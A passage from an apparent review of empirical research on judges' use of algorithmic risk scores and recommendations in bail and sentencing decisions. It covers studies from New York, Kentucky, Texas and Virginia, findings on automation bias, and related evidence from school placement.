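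The simulated New York court also had more control over defendants than Dane County's recommendations did. It chose between jail and release, and people in jail cannot run away and miss court. Dane County's recommendations concerned cash bail, which may change few people's behaviour. If the commissioners had followed those recommendations in every case, they would have imposed more needless cash bail than they did, so the New York result does not show that other courts' tools would make better decisions than their judges.

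### How many judges make systematic mistakes

The New York averages could hide both good and bad judges. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) developed a test for whether an individual decision-maker makes systematic prediction mistakes. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied it to the 25 judges with the most cases in the same New York data.

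The test allows judges to be as strict or lenient as they like, to apply different standards to younger and older defendants, and to use private information to predict risk. But a judge who predicts accurately should apply a single risk cutoff to everyone she holds to the same standard, releasing people below it and jailing people above it.

Rambachan and Ludwig divide defendants into ten bands by the risk predicted from their records. Suppose 40% of the people a judge releases from the top band miss court, and other judges' decisions show that at most 25% of the people she jails from the bottom band would have missed court if released. The judge fails the test because no single risk cutoff can explain both choices.

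Rambachan and Ludwig found that at least five of the 25 judges (20%) made systematic mistakes by this test, even if a judge's standards could vary with the defendant's race and age. The figure rose to 32% when standards could vary with race and with whether the charge was a felony. Where the data showed the direction of the error, these judges reacted too little to differences in risk. The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the two highest or two lowest risk bands.

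These results assume that a judge's private information can change her estimate of the risk but not how much risk she accepts. Suppose she is reluctant to jail parents of young children, and such parents miss court more often because they cannot find childcare. She may release them knowing the risk, but the records don't show who has children, so the test could count those releases as prediction mistakes.

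The 20% is a minimum, since others among these 25 judges may make mistakes that the test cannot detect. It isn't an estimate for judges in general, and New York substantially changed its bail rules in 2019.

### Teachers' referrals and grades

The main school studies compare ways of selecting students rather than comparing teachers' predictions with an algorithm's. They show some strengths and weaknesses of teachers' judgement, but they are weaker evidence about teachers than the New York studies are about judges.

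Card and Giuliano studied a large school district that changed how it found children for its gifted programme (*Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students*, 2015). Until 2005, the district considered only first- and second-graders whom parents or teachers had recommended, then narrowed the group using IQ scores and other evaluations (NBER, *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?*, 2015). This created a selective labels problem, because the district never learned whether the children nobody recommended would have qualified.

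The district, Broward County in Florida, then began screening all children, without changing the standard for admission. The shares of poor and minority students placed in the programme rose sharply. Card and Giuliano found that parents and teachers had systematically under-referred Black and Hispanic children, children from low-income families, children learning English, and girls. After the district suspended the screening in 2010 during budget cuts, the racial and ethnic gaps returned to their earlier size, according to Dynarski, in *Why Talented Black and Hispanic Students Can Go Undiscovered*. This reversal strengthens the case that the screening had narrowed the gaps.

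Parents and teachers both made referrals, so these results don't show how many children were missed because of teachers. The results are also about who meets an IQ standard, and a teacher who overlooks a child with a high IQ may still judge the class's reading accurately.

Teachers' grades did better in an experiment on college course placement. In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) worked with community colleges in New York State that used a standard test to decide who could start college-level maths and English and who had to take a remedial course first. In the colleges' past records, test scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed English and about 10% in maths. High school grades, which combine the judgements of many teachers over several years, typically explained another 10% in both subjects.

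Bergman and colleagues combined grades, test scores and other records in a formula that predicted whether a student would earn at least a C. Staff at each college chose a cutoff that they expected to keep pass rates the same. The experiment then randomly assigned 12,526 new students to placement by the formula or by the test alone. Neither students nor instructors knew who was in which group. The formula had these effects in the first term:

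| Change in the share of students, in percentage points | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in a college-level course | +6.6 | +32 |
| Enrolled in one | +2.6 | +14 |
| Passed one | +1.9 | +7 |

The English figures imply that about half of the additional students who enrolled passed. Across all college-level credits, the pass rate was 63% with the formula and 64% with the test. Students placed by the formula attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits, which cost tuition but don't count towards a degree.

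The formula was also more accurate when the two methods disagreed. Students whom only the formula would have placed in a college-level course passed more often than those whom only the test would have placed there, by 10 percentage points in maths and 12 in English. But the experiment compares one mechanical rule with another, so it doesn't show whether the formula would be more accurate than a teacher who looked at the same records.

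### Predicting success is not predicting benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the effect of jail on missed court dates is already known, so the judge only needs to predict what the defendant would do if released. A college deciding whether to place a student in a remedial course also needs to know how much the course will help, because the decision is meant to change what the student learns.

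Bergman and colleagues' formula predicts a student's chance of passing college-level maths if she starts it now. But the benefit of starting now depends on how that chance compares with her chance if she takes the remedial course first, and on the time and tuition the remedial course requires. Suppose one student has a 50% chance of passing either way, while another has a 65% chance now and an 85% chance after the remedial course. With a cutoff of 60%, the first student would have to take the remedial course even though it wouldn't improve her chance of passing, and the second would go straight into college-level maths when the remedial course would have helped her.

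Bergman and colleagues used random assignment to estimate this difference for groups of similar students. They estimate that only about 10% of students benefit from remedial maths and 6% from remedial English, so a rule based on benefit would have placed even more students directly in college-level courses than their formula did.

Gifted programmes raise the same problem. Earlier studies cited by Bergman and colleagues, including one by Card and Giuliano, found that advanced coursework did not change gifted students' test scores. In Broward County, schools filled the spare places in gifted classes with other children who had scored well on the district's standardised test. But these children made large gains in maths and reading, especially if they were Black or Hispanic, according to Dynarski.

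## What changed where courts adopted risk scores

In the New York simulation, the court followed the model in every case. Real judges can ignore a risk score, so researchers have studied what judges did in places that adopted one. In Kentucky, Texas and Virginia, decisions moved in the direction of the scores, but the effect later weakened. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decisions also changed, but mostly for reasons other than the scores. Like the Dane County trial, these studies found no clear sign that the scores reduced crime.

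### Bail in Kentucky and Texas

A 2011 law made risk assessments a mandatory part of bail decisions in Kentucky. In a 2018 study described by The Intercept (2020), law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. The rise was larger among people at low or moderate risk. Some of the people released this way would otherwise have paid bail and gone home, so the 13-point rise doesn't show how many more people stayed out of jail.

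By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial rise had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Her figures measure the effect of the whole law, whereas Albright analyzed the recommendations.

In Texas, the effect faded much faster. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large county that introduced its risk assessment policy overnight. They used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just either side of a cutoff, here the date of the switch, and assumes they are otherwise alike.

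Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5%, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. If the county had been detaining 40 of every 100 defendants, it would now detain three or four fewer. Neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime by defendants awaiting trial did not increase, but there was weaker evidence that nonviolent crime did.

The method is most reliable close to the date of the switch. Defendants arrested a few days apart in Travis County, which Sloan and colleagues studied, should be much alike, but those arrested months apart may differ in ways unrelated to the policy. The initial effect is therefore better established than the speed at which it faded.

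### When a score arrives with other reforms

In 2014, Mecklenburg County replaced its existing risk assessment with the PSA. It also changed other bail policies. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by the research organisation MDRC, estimated that the county used money bail less and kept a smaller share of defendants in jail than it would have without these changes. Fewer cases ended in guilty pleas and convictions, perhaps because people waiting at home have less reason to plead guilty than people who want to get out of jail.

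After the change, the county released more people with no sign that more of them missed court or picked up new charges, even though a higher share of defendants faced felony charges. But most of the shift in release conditions happened at an earlier step, before anyone had completed the PSA report. MDRC therefore concludes that the information in the report could have had at most a small effect on how judges set conditions.

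A study with only the dates and totals would have compared detention before and after 2014 and attributed the whole fall to the score. Counties often adopt a score because they already want to jail fewer people, so new policies on money bail, new training and pressure from senior judges may all begin in the same year. Conversely, if police start bringing more serious cases, detention may rise after adoption even though it would have risen further without the score.

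The Mecklenburg study also can't show what happens when judges who had no risk score are given one, because the county already had a different score.

One way to deal with this problem is to find cases in the same courts that the score doesn't cover. Researchers then compare the change in the two kinds of case, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the score = (after − before, in scored cases) − (after − before, in other cases)

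Anything that changes both kinds of case equally cancels out. A reform that affects only the scored cases does not.

### Virginia's sentencing score

This comparison was possible in Virginia because the state's risk score covered only some felonies. In the early 2000s, its courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies (drug offences, fraud and larceny) and people convicted of sex offences. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation of diversion, an alternative to jail or prison such as probation. For sex offenders, a high score raised the maximum sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. Judges could depart from either recommendation.

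Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just above and just below the risk-score cutoffs. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups had almost the same risk, so the recommendation itself must have influenced judges. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people who qualified.

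The second comparison used nearly 65,000 felony cases from before and after adoption, in fiscal years 2001 to 2004. The share of nonviolent offenders who went to jail or prison rose by 1 percentage point relative to other offenders, with a standard error of 0.8, so there was no clear change. Judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high scores, and the two shifts offset each other.

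This helps explain a second analysis of the same score, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. The study covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia and found that low-risk offenders received markedly less jail time, which can happen without the state jailing fewer people overall.

If the score had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, moving jail time towards them should have reduced crime. In the *Online Appendix* to the later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate that the share of people convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points (standard error 0.5). The plausible range runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.9, which makes a useful reduction unlikely.

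Some of their other estimates are less favourable to the score. Counting the three years from release rather than from sentencing gives a rise of 1.6 points. Taken alone, that rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is one of many measures, and new felony charges show no clear change. The result also depends on the comparison group. The rise is 1.3 points relative to drug, fraud and larceny offenders ineligible for scoring, and 0.1 points relative to people convicted of other kinds of offence. Together, these estimates suggest that the score had no effect on reoffending or raised it very slightly.

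The same appendix shows that after adoption, the share of defendants under 23 fell by 1.6 percentage points among the scored offences and by almost exactly as much among the other offences. With a simple before-and-after comparison, researchers might have mistaken the effects of an older group of defendants for the effects of the score. The difference-in-differences method removes those effects because the age shift was nearly the same in both groups of offences.

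Sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall after courts adopted the sex offender risk score, even though the score could only authorise longer ones. People just above a cutoff did receive sentences 34% longer than people just below it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency, but they did not test this directly.

### How Virginia's judges departed from the score

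Judges did not depart from the score at random. The appendix compares people who had the same risk score, the same guideline sentence and the same judge, and asks whose sentences were longer or shorter. The model also adjusts for a second, more detailed prediction of reoffending that takes race into account. Converted from logarithms to percentages, the differences are:

| Characteristic | Difference in sentence length |
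|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Judges depart furthest from the risk scores in their leniency towards young defendants, which probably reflects a principle more than a mistake. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame, but youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more. In Virginia, being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier terms of incarceration as an adult added 9, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group.

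The shorter sentences for unemployed people may have a similar explanation. Many risk scores count unemployment as a sign of risk, and a judge may not want to lock someone up for longer because they have no job. But the figures don't show whether this is the reason.

The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to defend. Adjusting for the prediction that includes race barely changes the gap, so differences in risk that the official score missed don't seem to explain it. Judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white, so their discretion added to Black defendants' disadvantage instead of correcting unfairness in the score. Virginia's records may still leave out facts that the judges knew.

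Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that adopting the score changed the racial gap in sentences across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants relative to white ones. Judges had treated the two groups differently before the score existed. The gap did grow in the courts where a low score had the most influence on judges, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently.

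The statewide averages therefore cover courts that used the score in very different ways. *Judging Risk*, which combines sentencing data from Virginia with a survey of judges, also reports that use varied widely and that judges disagreed about whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

### What following the score fully would have done

The score affected young defendants less than it could have because judges followed it only in part. Adoption raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. In the 2019 version's main simulation, where judges follow every recommendation, the increases are 15 points and 53%.

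Simulating full compliance is difficult because a recommendation against prison doesn't say exactly what should replace it. The appendix tries four sets of assumptions. The table gives the simulated changes in the chance of going to jail or prison, in percentage points:

| Assumed sentences | All scored defendants | Black relative to other defendants | Under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
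| No jail for anyone at low risk | −19.3 | +3.4 | +12.1 |
| As above, but 12 months in jail for low-risk people whose guideline sentence was prison | −7.3 | −0.2 | +7.6 |
| As in the second row, and the average sentence for their score and guideline for everyone else | +4.7 | −2.3 | +11.4 |
| No jail for anyone at low risk, and the average sentence for everyone else | −7.3 | +1.2 | +15.8 |

Young defendants fare worse under every assumption. The estimated racial effect changes direction between simulations, and none of the four estimates is clearly different from zero. Incarceration falls in three of the four simulations. The increase in the third simulation is probably an artefact. That simulation uses average sentences, which are almost never zero, so it counts nearly every high-risk person as incarcerated, including those whom judges had spared jail.

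In the journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac conclude that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, there would have been less incarceration but longer sentences for young defendants. Virginia let judges decide whether to follow the scores. Even if a legislator concerned mainly with the number of people in prison might accept that tradeoff, a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance might not.

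### Why crime did not fall in Virginia

The leniency towards young people is part of the explanation. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so judges who are lenient towards the young give up much of the benefit of using the score. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, may have mistaken such leniency for errors in judges' predictions.

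The objection is reasonable, but it can't explain all the errors in New York. Rambachan and Ludwig's test allowed judges to hold younger and older defendants to different standards, and at least a fifth of the judges still failed it. Blame is also less relevant to bail in New York than to sentencing, because judges there were supposed to base bail decisions only on the risk that a defendant would miss a court date.

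Prison itself may also have made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, cancelling the benefit of keeping them off the streets. Stevenson and Doleac tested this explanation by comparing people on either side of the diversion cutoff. Those who were more likely to be locked up committed fewer new offences over the following seven years, which did not support the explanation.

The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579, not far above the 0.5 that guessing gives. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more facts, including race and exact age, and it reached only 0.591, so a more sophisticated algorithm would have added little. They point out that Virginia scored a narrow group of people convicted of fairly minor offences, who are harder to tell apart than a mixture of all offenders.

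A rough calculation shows how small the gain might be. Suppose judges move six jail places per 100 defendants from people with a 15% chance of reoffending to people with a 25% chance. If jail prevented all their reoffending, there would be 0.6 fewer reoffenders per 100 defendants. The real gain would be smaller, because most people jailed for a few months can still reoffend later. Even a score that ranks people correctly can make little difference when the groups' risks are this similar and judges move only a few places.

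### The pooled evidence

The largest summary of such studies looks more favourable. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 studies and found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio here is the odds with a risk assessment divided by the odds without one. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common with a risk assessment.

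If courts would otherwise lock up 40% of people, an odds ratio of 0.63 means they lock up about 30%. If 30% of people would otherwise reoffend, an odds ratio of 0.85 means about 27% do.

However, over half of the 22 studies were at serious risk of bias. Pooling reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that many of the studies share. If most of their estimates of a score's effect include the effects of a wider reform, as an estimate from a simple study of Mecklenburg County would have, their average does too. The Virginia study, which had a comparison group, found no reduction in either incarceration or reoffending. The pooled figures therefore better describe the changes that tend to accompany adopting a score than the effect of the score itself.

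In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude more cautiously that risk assessments have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and they point to high rates of override. They didn't pool the studies' estimates, and they chose studies through targeted rather than exhaustive searches. But their conclusion fits the better-designed studies well.

### Why the effects fade

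A score's influence can fade harmlessly if judges learn from it and no longer need the printout, as may have happened in Dane County. Their decisions would then stay changed. In Kentucky and Travis County, decisions moved back toward their earlier pattern, so learning can't be the main reason the influence faded there.

The evidence from Virginia is less clear. Stevenson and Doleac report that judges appeared to use the score less over time, and take this as a sign that judges did not find it useful. But the score's effect on young defendants does not seem to have disappeared in the first few years. In the appendix, they repeat the estimate with data from one, three and four years on each side of adoption, and the relative increase in incarceration for defendants under 23 stays between 4 and 5 percentage points. If judges had stopped using the score after the first year, the estimates for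 the longer periods should have been smaller.

Judges may also go back to their old habits because the score gives them little information they want. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, reports an extreme example. The state introduced a sentencing score to help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison, but judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Interviews can't measure how often a score changes a sentence, and judges may not notice its influence, but such open contempt makes a large effect unlikely.

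Conflicting aims could have the same result. Legislatures often adopt a score to reduce the number of people in jail, but judges may think they were already jailing the right number. They may follow a new policy while it has everyone's attention and return to their own priorities later. Stevenson and Doleac expect scores to be a poor way of carrying out reform unless judges face a real penalty for departing from the recommendations. None of these studies tests that prediction, and a penalty would also discourage judges from departing when they have good reason to.

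Because the effect of a new score can fade, the result of an evaluation depends on how long it runs. In Travis County, a study that stopped after two months would show less detention, while one that averaged over several years might show almost no change. The effect may not fade everywhere. In Dane County, results for the full trial of about two and a half years still showed commissioners moving towards the recommendations, although an average over the whole period could hide some decline.

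### Evidence from outside the United States

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries that tested the accuracy of risk assessments. Evidence on how decisions change after courts adopt a score is much narrower, and they describe research on algorithmic risk assessment as overwhelmingly American. Their review covers mainly English-language studies, so it could easily miss Chinese-language work on the systems that suggest sentences or find similar past cases for judges in China.

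The American results may not apply to such systems. In Virginia and Kentucky, judges could ignore the advice with few consequences. The same advice could have a larger and more lasting effect where a court's leadership checks whether judges follow the software, or where departing from it affects a judge's career. The software's mistakes could also affect more decisions, since fewer judges would feel free to correct them.

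## Deference to recommendations and the fear of blame

A judge may follow a recommendation because it contains useful information about the defendant, or because following it offers some protection from blame if the defendant later commits a crime. Courts usually introduce risk scores and recommendations together, which makes the two reasons hard to separate. Albright studied an exception in Kentucky, where judges received risk levels first and recommendations later.

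### How Kentucky added a recommendation

Kentucky judges make their first bail decision over the phone, within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail. A pretrial officer, who works for the court, describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers used the same 12-question checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24. They could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the exact score.

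A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 kept this scoring but recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted judges to set money bail much less often. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been setting money bail in about two-thirds of all cases. To match that practice, the law would have had to recommend release without money bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The cutoff reflected how lenient legislators wanted judges to be, and the law did not change any defendant's predicted risk.

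### Two theories of why advice works

In Albright's model, judges weigh two possible costs to their own reputation. Let p be the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or face a new arrest, and let M be the cost to the judge if that happens. Let q be the chance that a defendant who gets money bail will stay in jail, and let J be the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when:

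p × M > q × J

The model assumes that nobody blames the judge if a defendant pays money bail and then commits a crime, because the judge was visibly strict.

If a recommendation only helps judges predict what defendants will do, it can change p but not M. Kentucky judges already had the risk levels, so on this theory the new recommendation should have made no difference.

Under the rival theory, a recommendation also lowers M, because a judge who followed it can share the blame with whoever wrote it. Suppose p is 15%, M is 10, q is 50% and J is 2. Releasing the defendant without money bail has an expected loss of 1.5 and setting money bail has an expected loss of 1, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation cuts M to 6, the expected loss from release falls to 0.9 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the defendant's risk has not changed. If this theory is right, judges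 should have become more lenient towards people at low or moderate risk but not towards people at high risk.

### The raw effect

Albright tested these predictions on more than 130,000 first bail decisions. Under the same law, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for some minor offences, so she left those offences out.

She first used difference-in-differences, with high-risk cases as the comparison group. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. The starting share was 31%, so this was an increase of about 50%. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13, as the blame theory would predict.

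This method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Albright found no sign that their trends diverged before the law, but she had less than three months of earlier data to check because the checklist had changed in March 2011.

A bigger problem is that the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, a discussion that had been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing the risk level for the first time. The 50% figure could therefore include the effect of the prediction as well as that of the recommendation.

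### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

Albright also compared defendants close to the cutoff. Someone with 13 points got the recommendation and someone with 14 did not, although their predicted risk was almost the same. But the person with 14 points also had a "high risk" label and was more likely to have a prior felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so she measured how much the gap in leniency at the cutoff changed after June 2011.

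The cutoff between low and moderate risk helps to correct for the new duty to discuss risk levels, because people on both sides of it got the same recommendation. The table shows how much more often people just below each cutoff avoided money bail than people just above it, in percentage points:

| Cutoff | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate: the label changes | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
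| Moderate to high: the label and the recommendation change | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

Only 16% of people with a risk score of 14 avoided money bail, so a change of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%. Part of the increase may come from judges paying more attention to the labels. The gap between low and moderate risk grew from 7.9 percentage points before the law to 9.9 afterwards. It should have stayed the same if judges had already been using the labels in every case, so the growth suggests that they had been using them in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

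If so, the law made labels matter in the remaining 20% of cases, and we need to subtract 20% of the label's effect from the 6.2 points. The full effect of the "high risk" label could be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1 points. Twenty percent of that is about 1.6 points, and subtracting it from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40%.

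This corrected range applies only to defendants near the cutoff, for whom the uncorrected increase was 40%. Albright cannot correct the 50% figure for the whole group in the same way, because the records don't show which judges had heard a risk level before the law. (Albright's March 2024 version put the increase at 50% for defendants near the cutoff too, and McKay gives the same figure.)

The range of 30 to 40% also does not account for sampling error, and it depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which comes partly from the short period before the law. If judges had used the labels in only half of cases, the same calculation would be consistent with the recommendation having had no effect.

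Albright's check on the most obvious cases doesn't depend on that estimate. She looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no points on the checklist, and so no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. A judge could hardly learn much about them from the label "low risk", yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66% to roughly 81%. This is the best evidence that the recommendation had an effect beyond the information in the label.

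### Was it fear of blame?

The Kentucky results fit the blame theory, and so do some officials' public statements. Albright cites a news report that New York City judges "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime. Those calls were partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Albright told McKay that in Kentucky "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

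The same pressure could affect people who work in schools. Albright quotes a school therapist who wondered how anyone could just let a person go after a tool had rated them high risk. But this anecdote doesn't show how often such pressure changes a decision.

Albright did not measure blame directly, and other explanations also fit her results. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy. They may have treated it as the default and not wanted to give a reason for departing from it, although the reason could be very short. Other parts of the law may have made judges more lenient towards lower-risk defendants.

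The recommendation may even have changed judges' predictions. Judges can't tell from a label such as "moderate risk" how many people with that label will miss court. When they learned that the legislature wanted these people released, they may have concluded that "moderate" meant a lower risk than they had thought. This explanation is less convincing for first-time defendants accused of a misdemeanour, but judges could still have overestimated the risk those defendants pose.

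Much of the law's effect had faded by 2016, well after Albright's data end, which is hard to explain with the blame theory. If judges had become lenient because the law protected them from blame, they should have stayed lenient as long as that protection lasted. The protection may have weakened as people forgot about the reform, or judges may have found that voters blamed them anyway.

Albright's study therefore gives good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions even when it adds little to the prediction, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason. In December 2025, the paper was still under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, according to her CV (Albright, 2025).

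### Unequal effects for Black and white defendants

In the March 2024 version of the paper, Albright also reported that the recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score. Before the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail at similar rates whether they were Black or white. Albright estimated that the recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because of differences in risk level. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

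The racial difference in the law's effect arose mostly because some judges followed the recommendation more than others, and those who saw more white defendants responded more strongly. Much less of it came from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

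She suggested that the recommendation may have given judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. But the link between a judge's response and the share of their defendants who were Black was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural.

The April 2025 version leaves out the whole racial analysis and gives no reason, so the omission doesn't show that the finding was wrong. But people who cite the finding should say that it comes from the earlier version.

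### Judges before an election

If judges follow advice because they fear blame, they should follow it more when a visible mistake would do them more harm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* by studying bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election.

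An approaching election increases the harm to a judge if a defendant they release commits a crime (M in Albright's formula), but it doesn't change how risky the defendant is (p). The timing is therefore more direct evidence of fear of blame than anything in the Kentucky data.

The algorithm may still have had little to do with it. Judges may want to look tough before an election, and high-risk defendants are the obvious people to be tough on. Without an algorithm, judges might have detained many of the same people.

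Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra detention did not clearly improve safety or court attendance. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least through elections of this kind, will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

Fear of blame can make judges more lenient or harsher, depending on the recommendation they receive. In Kentucky, a recommendation against money bail may have made leniency safer for judges. A recommendation to detain someone makes leniency riskier, especially before an election.

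### How to test for automation bias

A judge who follows advice to avoid blame is deferring to it, but this is automation bias only if other available information shows that the advice is wrong. To test for automation bias, researchers need to separate cases where the advice is right from cases where it is wrong. If people make more mistakes in the cases with wrong advice when they see the advice than when they don't, the advice has misled them.

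Suppose people decide 100 cases, and the advice is wrong in 20 of them. The table shows how many they get right:

| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| With advice | 64 | 9 | 73 |

The advice improves decisions overall, but it also causes four extra mistakes when it is wrong. If it had produced only four extra correct decisions in the other 80 cases, the total would be 65 with or without advice. A study that counted only total errors would then find no effect, even though people were following bad advice.

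This test is hard to apply to risk scores because a bad outcome doesn't prove that the score was wrong. Some low-risk people will miss court even if the score is well calibrated. Researchers need cases in which something in the file, such as a miscounted conviction or a long stay in hospital, should have led the judge to doubt the score. They also have to deal with the selective labels problem.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two that used risk scores. In an experiment by Green and Chen, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm. They could have matched it by copying it every time, so on average they followed it too little. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants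 differed by race.

In the other experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and co-authors, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the advice. This share is low partly because people have no reason to change a prediction that already matches the advice. If participants had initially agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases, for example, and every change was towards its advice, they would have changed their prediction in almost a quarter of the cases where they disagreed, a similar share to the commissioners in Dane County.

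Neither the 7% figure nor Green and Chen's average result shows how often people followed advice that was wrong. Experiments like these also leave out most of the blame that a judge might face, since a participant who makes a bad prediction risks losing a small bonus rather than an election. They may therefore underestimate how much judges defer to advice when their reputations are at stake.

### Do judges rely on the advice too much?

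Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges. They think lawyers should be less afraid of automation bias because judges often override the recommendations, the effects on decisions are modest, and the influence of Virginia's score appears to have declined.

Albright's study, which their review doesn't cite, weakens part of this argument. A 15-point rise among obviously low-risk defendants is not a modest effect, and it suggests that the recommendation itself changed judges' decisions.

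But Albright's results don't show automation bias either. Judges who stopped setting money bail for first-time defendants accused of misdemeanours were probably following good advice. Albright studied only bail decisions, not missed court dates or new arrests, so her results can't show whether judges made more mistakes. Kentucky judges also didn't follow the recommendation automatically. Adding the 15-point rise to the starting share of 31% suggests that they still set money bail for about half of the people for whom the law recommended against it.

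The Dane County trial found no significant change in total errors, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider reassuring. As the invented example shows, judges could still have made more mistakes in cases where the advice was wrong. High override rates don't rule this out, because a judge may override good advice in one case and follow bad advice in another.

A study of older sentencing guidelines comes closer to the right test. Bushway, Owens and Piehl looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Albright reports that errors in either direction affected the sentences judges gave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the same study, but as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

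The study shows that a mistaken recommendation can change the sentence in a real case. It doesn't prove automation bias in the use of risk scores, because people calculated the recommendations and judges may not have had time to check the arithmetic. But a judge who trusts a risk score without checking the record behind it could accept an error in the same way. The evidence so far supports a narrower conclusion than Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's: judges don't follow risk scores blindly, but researchers have rarely tested what judges do when a score is wrong.

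## When judges override the advice, and whether they are right to

An override can correct a mistake in the advice or add a new one. The share of a judge's released defendants who get into trouble doesn't show which it did, because a judge who releases more people usually releases riskier ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) therefore compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants.

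### Separating leniency from skill

Misconduct here means missing court or facing a new arrest before the case ends. The comparison for each judge is:

effect of overriding = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Both rates cover only released defendants. The algorithm releases people with the lowest risk scores first, until it has released as many as the judge did.

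Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 70 of every 100 defendants. The table shows four invented judges who see similar groups of 100:

| Judge | Released | Misconduct among those the judge released | Misconduct if the algorithm released the same number | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) | 0 |
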